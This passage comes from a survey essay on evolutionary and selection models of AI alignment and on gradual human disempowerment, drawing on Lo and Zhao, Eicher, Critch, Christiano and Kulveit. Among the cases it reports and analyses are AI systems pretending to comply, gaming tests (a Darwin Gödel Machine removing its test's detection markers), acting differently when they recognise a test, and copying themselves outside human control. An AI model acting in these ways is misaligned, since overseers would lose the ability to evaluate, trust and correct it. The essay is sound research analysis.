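- The hedge, p/c, is the value of alignment as insurance. It is larger when failures are common and alignment is cheap.
- Leakage is what alignment loses because self-directed copies sometimes get help without paying for it.
- Substitution is what alignment loses because the lineage can repair itself.

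With a failure probability of 0.02 and an alignment cost of 0.1, the formula gives:

| Human accuracy | Self-repair, relative to human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | None | 20% | 12% | 0 | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 12% | 12% | None |

Without self-repair, accuracy has to exceed about 85.5% for any alignment to survive, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Even with perfect accuracy, alignment disappears once the lineage's own repair capacity reaches about 20% of humans' capacity.

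Rewards in normal times help much more. Suppose people also give the copies they choose a bonus worth a fraction B of a self-directed copy's normal output. The hedge then becomes p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB). At 90% accuracy, a 5% bonus raises the favoured share from 8% to 21%. At the same accuracy, a 12.5% bonus makes rB equal to c, so aligned copies grow as fast as self-directed ones in normal cycles. Because they also do better after failures, selection favours full alignment however rare failures are.

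The favoured mixture also requires copies to choose independently, and copies of one model often don't. In Anthropic's repeated game, the agents all cheated at the same time. Lo and Zhao show that if all copies in a lineage act alike, selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same failure rate and cost, no bonus and no self-repair, people would have to be more than 99.4% accurate for selection to favour full alignment.

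### Lineages that need less help

A lineage might find a more efficient way to get its copies restored than serving people. In the example with perfect accuracy, each 1% of output that a lineage devotes to service secures the restoration of 10% of its copies. If devoting 1% to spare servers and automatic recovery would restore more than that, selection favours doing so instead. The change is abrupt, with the whole 2% of output that the lineage devoted to service going to servers and recovery.

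How soon this might happen depends on what has failed. Spare copies of a model's weights are easy to keep, but power stations, chip supplies and legal permission to operate are much harder to back up. More accurate targeting delays the change because a lineage then gets more protection for each unit of service.

Alignment can also fade without new technology if a growing AI population has to split a fixed amount of human help. Suppose a lineage can restore 1% of its copies by itself, and people can at first restore every aligned copy. The favoured share is then 19%. If the number of copies grows tenfold while human help stays the same, the favoured share falls to 10%. It reaches zero after about twentyfold growth.

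This kind of dilution applies to repairs that use up scarce labour or equipment, but Lo and Zhao point out that one software patch can serve any number of copies. Dilution is also limited if the lineage can't grow without people, because failures then keep reducing its numbers and help becomes plentiful again.

### Leaving the checking to others

Somebody has to check which systems deserve help, which takes time and money. If everyone benefits equally from the alignment that results, each person does better by leaving the checking to others. In the model, people inherit either the habit of checking or the habit of helping at random. Those who check have fewer descendants, so checking dies out and alignment disappears with it.

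With no self-repair and the same numbers as before, 71% of people would have to check even if those who did were always right, and 89% would have to if they were right 90% of the time. Checking can sustain itself if those who do it keep enough of the benefit, but only if enough people already take part. More checking then produces more alignment, which makes checking more rewarding. With too few people, checking and alignment both decline through the same feedback.

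Buyers in Ely and Szentes's economy monitor too little because their monitoring also benefits other buyers. A firm that audits its AI supplier today faces the same incentive, since its audit helps every other customer of that supplier. This incentive doesn't depend on inheritance, and it is hard to believe that people inherit a habit of auditing AI systems or that selection over human generations would determine how much they audit. The model leaves out the usual remedy, which is for a public body to pay for the checking out of taxes.

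### When some alignment is too little

Selection favours the share of alignment that is best for the lineage's growth, which may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

g + Λ[fb − (1 − f)d]

Here g is the growth rate without AI, f is the aligned share, b is the benefit of aligned behaviour, and d is the damage done by self-directed behaviour. The influence of AI, Λ, rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If Λ can grow without limit, the human population is safe in the long run only if f is above d/(b + d). An aligned share of 20% would be enough only if aligned behaviour did more than four times as much good as self-directed behaviour did damage. At 8%, the good would have to be about twelve times the damage.

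If alignment falls short and the AI population can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero. A lineage that can't repair itself can't cause this. As people become fewer, they restore fewer copies, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply, and the damage it does shrinks soon enough that people don't die out.

Chance matters between these extremes. In simulations where a larger human population could repair more, Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of failures from the same starting point. Alignment rose above the required share within ten human generations in 52% of them. In the two runs they illustrate, people thrived after five early failures but declined after only one. The early failures had slowed the growth of AI and given people time to build up their capacity.

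Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, without bonuses or self-repair. Alignment was enough for humans to survive in 2.4% of them. A 20% bonus raised this to 36%. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has measured the parameters' ranges and there is no record of suitable failures from which to estimate p.

The bleak results also depend on assuming that self-directed behaviour harms people. A firm that sells useful software and reinvests all its profit would count as self-directed, although its customers gain from every sale. If such trade does more good than harm, d is negative and people need no extra service to survive.

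### Penalties and pretence

People can also punish instead of reward. Suppose they reduce the copying of any system that they judge to be self-directed, and that they misjudge one system in ten. A system can ignore them, comply at a cost of 10% of its growth, pretend to comply at a cost of 15%, or copy itself through channels they don't control at a cost of 20%. With growth in the absence of any costs or penalties set at 1, Lo and Zhao get these results:

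| Penalty | Ignores people | Complies | Pretends | Escapes | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Ignoring |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Complying |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pretending |

Selection favours real compliance only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty is less of a disadvantage than complying, while a stronger one mostly hurts honest systems that people have misjudged, because systems that only pretend to comply are never penalised.

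More accurate evaluation would widen this range. If people misjudged one system in twenty, even a penalty of 100% would favour compliance. But if pretending took fewer resources than complying, no penalty would favour compliance.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a real case that resembles pretence. One of Anthropic's models almost never misbehaved in tests, but internal analyses showed that it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved more.

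Penalising AI systems also requires people who can manage without them. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours a population in which the share of people who stay independent of AI equals the chance of an AI breakdown in a human generation, divided by the disadvantage of staying independent. If the chance of a breakdown is 3% and the disadvantage is 30%, the share is 10%. As AI becomes more reliable, people have less reason to keep the skills they would need to control it.

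### After control ends

Suppose control works and almost every system is aligned, but people then lose the power to decide which systems spread. If they also restore copies at random after failures, alignment puts systems at a disadvantage and brings no offsetting benefit. With a 5% disadvantage and rare failures, a population that is 99% aligned takes about 90 cycles to become half aligned, as in the simplest use of the replicator equation. That is roughly 22 to 90 years if each cycle lasts three months to a year.

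Alignment can last much longer if people keep favouring aligned systems. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. The average system was still at least 87% aligned over the first human generation after control ended, although selection favoured long-run shares of 20% to 48%. The populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those shares.

People would therefore have a long time to respond, but they might mistake a slow decline for stability. The slow pace also weakens the survival results, because they assume that AI behaviour adjusts to human help immediately.

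A developer can undo alignment much faster than selection can. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that learns from human rewards when to put a rule before a task. Later training that rewards only the task gradually reverses this habit. The amount of training needed to reverse it grows in proportion to the agent's experience of human rewards, unless the agent forgets old experience. Even before the habit has reversed, the agent may occasionally break the rule.

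### Selection by test scores

In the models described so far, people judge systems directly, with some rate of error, but developers mostly rely on tests. In Eicher's simulations, an AI model is a collection of "beliefs", each represented by two numbers, its effect on an alignment test and its real value to the world. Each test question activates some of the model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average effect of those beliefs. Models with higher scores tend to have more copies in the next generation, and real value has no influence on copying.

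Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value, even if there is no intention to deceive. The important quantity is the correlation between score and value, which is 1 if the test measures value perfectly and 0 if it measures something unrelated.

In the simplest version, with 50 runs for each setting, deceptive beliefs ended up as 35% of all beliefs when the correlation was 0 and disappeared when it was 1. With a correlation of 0, they would have started at 25%, so selection had made them more common. The final scores were almost the same at every correlation, so nobody could have told a good population from a bad one by the scores alone.

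Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups. Benign beliefs have high value and high scores, neutral ones are low on both, and deceptive ones have negative value but score as well as the benign ones. Selection removes neutral beliefs but doesn't favor benign beliefs over deceptive ones, so which of the two takes over depends on chance. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Part of that rise is probably due to how deceptive beliefs were counted, since some beliefs from the neutral group also have negative value and raise the score. When 30% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, the average population had no positive value.

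Mutation made the scores more misleading. When Eicher let new beliefs replace old ones at random under strong selection, the average final score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. Real value did not improve, and it fell slightly as selection became stronger.

### Better evaluators and changing tests

Eicher tried several remedies and compared each with an unchanged test:

- Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not raise scores, and it reduced real value by 0.06.
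- Making evaluators steadily better at recognising value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Real value rose by about 0.05, which was on the border of statistical significance, and scores fell.
- Combining both with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value by 0.12, with no significant change in scores.

Only the combination of all three remedies reduced deception and increased value without lowering scores, though it did not eliminate deception. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

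A simple example explains the result. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of helpful systems and pretenders, which score equally well. If better evaluators reject 10% of the pretenders in each round, about 12 remain for every 100 helpful systems after 20 rounds. Mutation can then supply helpful variants to replace the rejected pretenders, and a changing test makes it harder for a new kind of pretender to spread. If the evaluators can't recognise value, changing the questions only rewards different pretenders. The simulation improves the evaluators simply by raising the correlation, so it doesn't show how real evaluators could improve.

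### Would objective tests be safer?

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each gets. If a system can gain computing power by deceiving the evaluators as well as by being capable, selection favours both capability and deception. For example, a system with 80 points of capability and 15 of deception gets more computing power than one with 90 points of capability and no deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgment.

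Objective tasks would remove the chance to flatter a judge, but systems can cheat on them too. Lo and Zhao, in their work on agent-directed evolution, cite a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers its test used to detect made-up tool use. Scores can also mislead when no system cheats. In *DarwinX* (2026), evolving agents went from 50.5% to 100% on the tasks used for selection but solved only 68.3% of unseen tasks. The agent that best fitted the selection tasks was not the best on new ones, so the researchers got better results by keeping a varied population.

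*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves that selecting the top scorer can even make a system worse while its reported results improve. Suppose every proposed change makes an agent one point worse, but random error typically shifts each measured change by three points. A developer who tries ten changes per round and keeps the best one if it seems to help will adopt a change in 99% of rounds. The reported gain will average over three points, although each adopted change makes the agent one point worse. Longer tests make adopting a harmful change less likely, while trying more changes per round makes it more likely. The proof assumes new test questions in every round, and reusing old ones may make the developer more cautious.

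This kind of failure can occur in a single round of selection. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents produced programs for a genetics task, and the researchers picked the top scorer on a simplified test. In one set of programs, picking from more candidates led to worse results on the full benchmark, because a few bad programs did extremely well on the simplified test. Another set without such programs showed no decline.

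Developers also have commercial reasons to select this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how they could privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points.

### How people fund and replace AI systems now

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the model versions sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one setting. A leading version's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in its first year. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer versions from rival developers. Developers typically stopped serving a version after 16 months, by which time it earned little.

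Selection among versions is therefore already fast, but customers select mainly for capability and price. Zhang and colleagues attribute a version's decline to its rivals' growing capability, and their data include no measure of alignment. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, while large companies that have built a model into their own systems probably switch more slowly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists lost conversation history among the drawbacks of switching.

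This fits Lo and Zhao's model only partly. Customers rarely restore an old version after a failure, because they can buy a better one, so a lineage has to mean a developer's whole series of models, in which each version passes something on to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries forward loses half its value in roughly 12 to 17 months, much more slowly than a single version does.

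Most support also arrives as regular income rather than as rescue after a disaster, so today's economy is closer to the version of the model with bonuses. This is encouraging because a moderate bonus can achieve what rescue alone cannot. Customers pay more for models they prefer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that in 2025, closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter at several times the price of open ones. That premium might reflect capability, convenience or habit, but nothing suggests that customers were paying for service to humanity.

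When people ask for a retired system back, they may not be judging whether it served them well. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* that some users were still campaigning for GPT-4o's return eight months after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. One supporter praised how well it followed jokes and tone. A model that is pleasant to talk to may not be good for its users, so affection could be a poor guide to which systems to help.

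Companies can also withdraw an AI system regardless of what its users prefer. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched off older versions of GPT-4 and o1 for outside developers on 23 October 2026. Such decisions support the argument that AI systems are still domesticated, and they give a few companies more influence over which systems survive than either model allows for.

Eicher's simulations fit what happens inside those companies better than they fit the market. Customers seldom see alignment scores, but a developer can use them to decide which version to release and which to train further. But developers can look inside a model, withdraw it or retrain it, while the simulated evaluators can only change how often it is copied. Nobody yet knows the crucial number, the correlation between test scores and real value, for any deployed system.

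## Firms and governments that no longer need people

People can decide which AI systems spread only while firms and governments have to take people's wishes into account. They do so partly because of law and conscience, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys voluntarily. Automation reduces that need even if every agent does what its principal intends, and this obedience makes an agent a better substitute for an employee.

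### Processes that outlast their members

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is "agent-agnostic" because it hardly matters who plays which role. Whoever is in front chooses the route, and different people can be in front at different times. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one walker away from the restaurant.

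Critch thinks competition between companies works the same way. A company that automates too little loses business until it catches up or a more automated company takes its place. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI may change who automates first without changing how far automation goes. Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving agents better goals. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he supports a proposal to use market-like competition to find good ways of regulating AI.

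### The production web

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers and ends with human extinction. People lose a different kind of control at each step:

| What happens | What people lose |
|---|---|
| Managers let an AI assistant run their staff | Day-to-day decisions |
| Companies that automate less fall behind | The option of staying out |
| Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade mainly with one another | Influence as suppliers and trading partners |
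| Software and robots replace nearly all of these companies' workers | The power to strike |
| The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies | The records that regulators rely on |
| Boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or appeasing them | Informed control by owners |
| The companies' sites become well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs | The ability to shut the companies down |
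| The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen | Their lives |

Someone could still reverse the process until the last two steps, though doing so would become increasingly difficult. Few people would want to, because goods are cheap and plentiful and workers leave with generous retirement packages. The law doesn't do much to prevent it either, because competition authorities mostly ask whether consumers are worse off, and for a long time they aren't.

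Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. The fastest version takes only a few years. Critch uses the versions to show that the outcome doesn't depend on who does what. But he wrote all of them to end the same way, so they illustrate this idea more than they support it.

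### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, debated the story with Critch after it appeared. He mainly asked what happens to the money the companies make. An aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then pay the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on food, clean water or anything else. If the companies in the story keep reinvesting against their shareholders' wishes, he argued, they are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and better alignment of individual systems would prevent the disaster.

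Christiano also asked why nobody gets a warning. An aligned AI chief executive that saw trouble coming would explain it to the board and look for a deal with other companies. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories.

Christiano also does not see why the argument should apply only to machines, since people already compete, and those who produce and invest more gain influence. He considers the coordination problem among reasonably aligned AI systems very similar to the one that people and institutions already face, so he would generally prefer work on existing institutions to technical research on groups of AI agents.

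Finally, Christiano thinks that looking after people costs too little to make them lose the competition. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, and one group reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the fall is closer to a third. Growing 10,000-fold would take about 310 years at 3% a year, or 35 years at 30%.

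### Critch's answers

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and can decline. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wants the others to keep their meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Firms that race to drop their safety restraints face the same problem, and competition law may make it harder for boards to agree on a solution.

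Christiano considers this chief executive a central example of misalignment because it keeps its owners content while moving further from what they want.

Critch also worried that organisations that want only to grow might cooperate with one another more easily than organisations with richer goals, because "more output" is a simpler aim to agree on than a good life for people. Christiano asked how this would work in practice, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money and competition would select against it. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies that serve their shareholders could make the same deal.

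Another participant, Carl Shulman, argued that governments could force a slowdown if honest AI advisers told leaders that unregulated competition was likely to kill them. The United States, its allies and China produce a large share of the world's output, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century, compared with about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

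This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. If an aligned agent is one that pursues what its principal intends, the chief executive is a borderline case, because the board did choose speed over control. There is also the factual question of how much faster a company grows when nobody checks it. If the advantage is as small as in Christiano's savings example, people may have centuries to respond. If unchecked companies doubled in size relative to the others every year, they would grow from 1% of the economy to half of it in under seven years. Neither Critch nor Christiano had data on the size of this advantage. They also disagree about whether aligned agents could negotiate an agreement in time, or whether people need to design better ways of bargaining first.

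### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and the state. It applies the word "aligned" to whole social systems, so that an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply because the systems can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

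In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI takes over the work, people lose wages and spend less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. This process can begin before AI can do the job, because firms and students who expect AI to take over an occupation stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes AI more necessary.

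Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people stay rich but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. If it is absolute, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even if entertainment is almost free.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI agents can write, spread and act on ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues see a mild early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

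Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and officials use their judgment when they apply a rule. Automated forces might never refuse, and AI systems might write laws that only other AI systems could follow.

The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. This is evidence that the source of a government's money affects its responsiveness, though not in every case. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. However, Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.

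### What a government loses in a strike

A hypothetical example shows how citizens' bargaining power depends on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. A country produces $1,000 billion a year, and its government taxes wages and profits at 30%. In a year-long protest, half the workers strike and the other half keep working but refuse to pay tax on their wages. In this example, output falls by exactly the wages of those who strike, and profits don't change.

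| | Labour share of 60% | Labour share of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages before the protest | $600 billion | $50 billion |
| Output lost | $300 billion | $25 billion |
| Tax revenue before the protest | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Tax revenue lost | $180 billion | $15 billion |
| Tax revenue left | $120 billion | $285 billion |

The government loses 60% of its revenue at the higher labour share and would probably have to negotiate, but it loses only 5% at the lower share and could wait for the protest to end.

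In the example's first case, profits would fall too because many machines would stand idle, so the protest would be more powerful than it appears in the table. In the second, if AI systems needed people to repair them after a breakdown, a few thousand technicians could have power out of proportion to their wages. The labour share is therefore only a rough guide to bargaining power. Citizens may also still have votes, which don't depend on wages, but they would have less to withhold if a government ignored an election result.

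### Why the three may not correct each other

People could try to use one system to repair another, for example by voting for a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off, but argue that it moves the problem to the state. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for their income. In the invented country with a 5% labour share, the government could respond to a protest by stopping the protesters' payments.

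Regulating culture carries a similar risk, because a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government avoids that danger, but it also means that any changes in the culture have more influence on the government.

Influence also spreads harm between systems as easily as good. For decades, tobacco companies spent money to shape public attitudes and the law. AI companies likewise have reasons to oppose rules that would reduce their profits, and they can spend more on opposing them as they grow richer. This could happen even if every AI system behaved well.

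Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over all three systems, and possibly die out. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance of extinction from this kind of gradual handover. Three years earlier, he had put the chance at at least 10%. They propose human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that represent individual people, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

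### Criticisms and replies

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, raised an objection much like Christiano's with David Duvenaud, one of the six authors. Wiblin argued that if people own the AI systems, all the profits flow back to people, who end up richer and more powerful than before. Duvenaud agreed that such protections were worth setting up. It is less clear whether they would last. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Their example is only partly alarming, since they lost power to other people and mostly remained comfortable. But people who own no shares would depend on redistribution from the start.

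An online essay, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's control, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent and a better decision-maker might get people more of what they want. It also argues that a gradual loss of influence, unlike a sudden AI takeover, would give people time to understand what was happening and use powerful AI to respond.

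This is a strong reason not to treat every delegated decision as a defeat. But it holds only if people would notice the problem while they could still act on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same process to weaken elections, strikes and public debate, which people would need in order to respond. AI advisers could help, as Shulman argued, but much depends on whom they serve. Many agents will have a company or a ministry as their principal, and an agent perfectly aligned with a ministry may not warn citizens that the ministry has stopped needing them.

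The philosopher Jedlička makes the most detailed published criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that the theory contains only feedback that makes matters worse and treats people as onlookers. People respond to what they think a technology will do to them, often before it happens. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. The next workers to lose their jobs may be highly skilled professionals, who could be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

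Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments stop unrest before it becomes effective. Jedlička thinks they give conflict too little attention, and he is probably right that people are unlikely to lose power without it. But his examples give less reason to expect resistance to succeed, since he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects many workers and companies to depend on AI for their living and to defend it. Resistance would probably achieve most if it came early, while employers still needed the people resisting.

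### How slowly organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

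Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

The difference in pace could matter a lot. If the labour share in the invented country fell from 60% to 5% at one percentage point a year, the change would take 55 years. With an election every four years, voters would have at least 13 chances to respond. At five points a year, the change would take 11 years, and voters would have two or three chances.

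An economy can still change quickly when the organisations in it change slowly. In Critch's story, the result is the same whether the banks automate or new automated banks replace them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) has a formal model that allows for both. In one case, firms combine people and machines and steadily reduce their human share as AI improves. In the other, each firm uses only people or only machines, and the human firms can disappear all at once when machine production becomes cheaper. In this second case, an observer might see little change in the human firms until just before they closed.

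Not all of the obstacles are worth keeping. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, and they want to find out whether drug testing can become faster. But some delays exist because a person has to understand and approve a decision. Reformers will need to distinguish these delays, which give people a say, from those that only waste time. A slow pace helps only if people use the time for work such as reforming institutions and making society more resilient, as Kapoor and colleagues want to do.

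### Signs of falling influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest economic measures including labour's share of output, AI's share as a separate category, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could track how much widely viewed content comes from people. For government, they could track how complicated laws have become and how much AI contributes to policy, policing and the courts.

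These figures would measure how much people delegate, which is not quite the same as how much influence they have. A minister who uses AI to draft a bill may still get exactly the law she wanted. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. With that definition, researchers could look for it by following the same institutions over time.

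More direct evidence would come from cases where people and an institution want different things. Researchers could check whether strikes of a given size still win concessions, and whether government policy still changes when public opinion does. They could also count how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations. A falling count could mean that the recommendations have improved or that the officials have stopped reading them. An agency could find out which by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows to be bad and checking whether officials overrule it.

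It also matters whether people could recover lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale for human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and it distinguishes the present level from the chance of a permanent loss. A country might score low today and still have courts and elections that could restore its citizens' influence. The scale is still only a concept, and it doesn't specify how to score a society in which a few people have great influence and the rest have none.

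Researchers have measured very little of this. The main exception is the labour share, which Kulveit and colleagues report has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. By that measure, the process they fear had not begun when they wrote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, and distinguishes it from taking a chatbot's advice. It studies individual users and only predicts the link to institutions. It suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. Those teams could come to do much of the important work if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. No study has yet measured whether companies or governments respond less to people as they automate. In his conversation with Wiblin, Duvenaud described research on the problem as still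 in "beta".

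## What a simulation must specify and how to test it

Suppose twenty firms repair boilers in one town, and each has an agent that diagnoses faults and sends quotes through the same website. A few of the agents sometimes recommend a part that the boiler doesn't need. To predict whether this habit will spread, someone would have to write down at least the following:

- What the agents pursue, and what others can see of it. Customers see the quote and the firm's reviews, but not the agent's instructions.
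- Who deals with whom. An unneeded part is easier to spot when a customer has three quotes to compare.
- What each outcome pays, including the profit on an unneeded part and the cost of getting caught.
- What spreads, who copies it and how faithfully. A firm might copy a rival's instructions word for word, or only imitate what it has heard about them.
- How people and institutions respond, for instance with complaints, bans or inspections.
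- How long each cycle of copying takes.
- Which effect on people counts. Customers could waste less money on parts while more of them sat in cold homes.

The main formal models fill in this list very differently:

| | Chassang | Ely and Szentes | Pinter | Lo and Zhao | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' behaviour | Share beer or keep it, with rules on trade | Build a fixed number of copies | Weigh profit against a private score | Serve people or make copies | Develop AI carefully or carelessly |
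| What others see | A partner's type | Everything, nothing or a noisy signal | The agent's goal | Who served them, with some errors | A rival's last choice |
| Who deals with whom | Random pairs of farms | Buyers and sellers of machines | Firms and workers | People and lineages of AI | Rival firms |
| What pays | Beer kept for expansion | Copies that owners keep | Profit and score | Copies made or restored | The prize and regular income |
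| What spreads | A farm's rules | A machine's software | Nothing | A tendency to serve people | Successful firms' strategies |
| How people respond | They don't | They buy, unplug or scrap machines | They choose capacity and checks | They restore, reward or punish | They don't, during the race |
| Unit of time | Round | Round | None | Training cycle | Round |
| Outcome measured | Beer for humans | Consumption | Expected income | Human population | Firms' average payoff |

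Two of these models can therefore give different results without either being wrong about AI. Selfish farms can spread freely in Chassang's game because nobody outside it responds, whereas Lo and Zhao's lineages sometimes need people's help. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because people could receive plenty of beer and still be unable to switch the farms off. Dating any of the models' predictions requires outside information about how often firms update or replace their agents.

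### Equations or language models

Equations are manageable when there are only a few types. If 100 farms are each either generous or selfish, and only the number of each type matters, the population has 101 possible states. Chassang could prove results for this case. Three types give 5,151 states, which a computer can handle, and Chassang used three types to check the conclusions. Ten types would give about 4 trillion states, and constitutions written in ordinary language would give far more.

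The drawback of this simplicity is that the modeller has to decide in advance what the types are. A model with two types cannot represent a farm whose promise to humans has only become vaguer, but this happened to many promises when a language model ran the farms.

Simulations with language models can reveal such surprises, but they are slow and expensive. One run of the farming game takes up to 40,000 decisions, because 100 farms each make four per round for 100 rounds. To save money, Chassang sped up evolution with high rates of replacement and rewriting, so the results are little guide to how long a norm would last in practice. The results also depend on the wording of the prompts and the choice of model, so Chassang considers it uninformative to simulate every possible constitution. He used the equations to choose which ones to try.

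One compromise between the two methods, proposed in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, is to ask a language model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, fit a simple formula to its answers, and simulate the formula instead of the model. In the boiler market, 400 trial quotes would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often an agent adds unneeded parts. A laptop could then simulate any number of firms. Whether this works depends on how the agents interact and what they remember. A formula fitted to separate quotes would probably fail if agents learned from one another's reviews.

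*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose a model and a general attitude for their assistant. Less successful users imitate more successful ones, and choices occasionally change at random. When an assistant's model or attitude changes, it draws a new strategy to match. Under moderate selection, the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix of types and never settled on one, so the last round's results alone could mislead.

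### Controls

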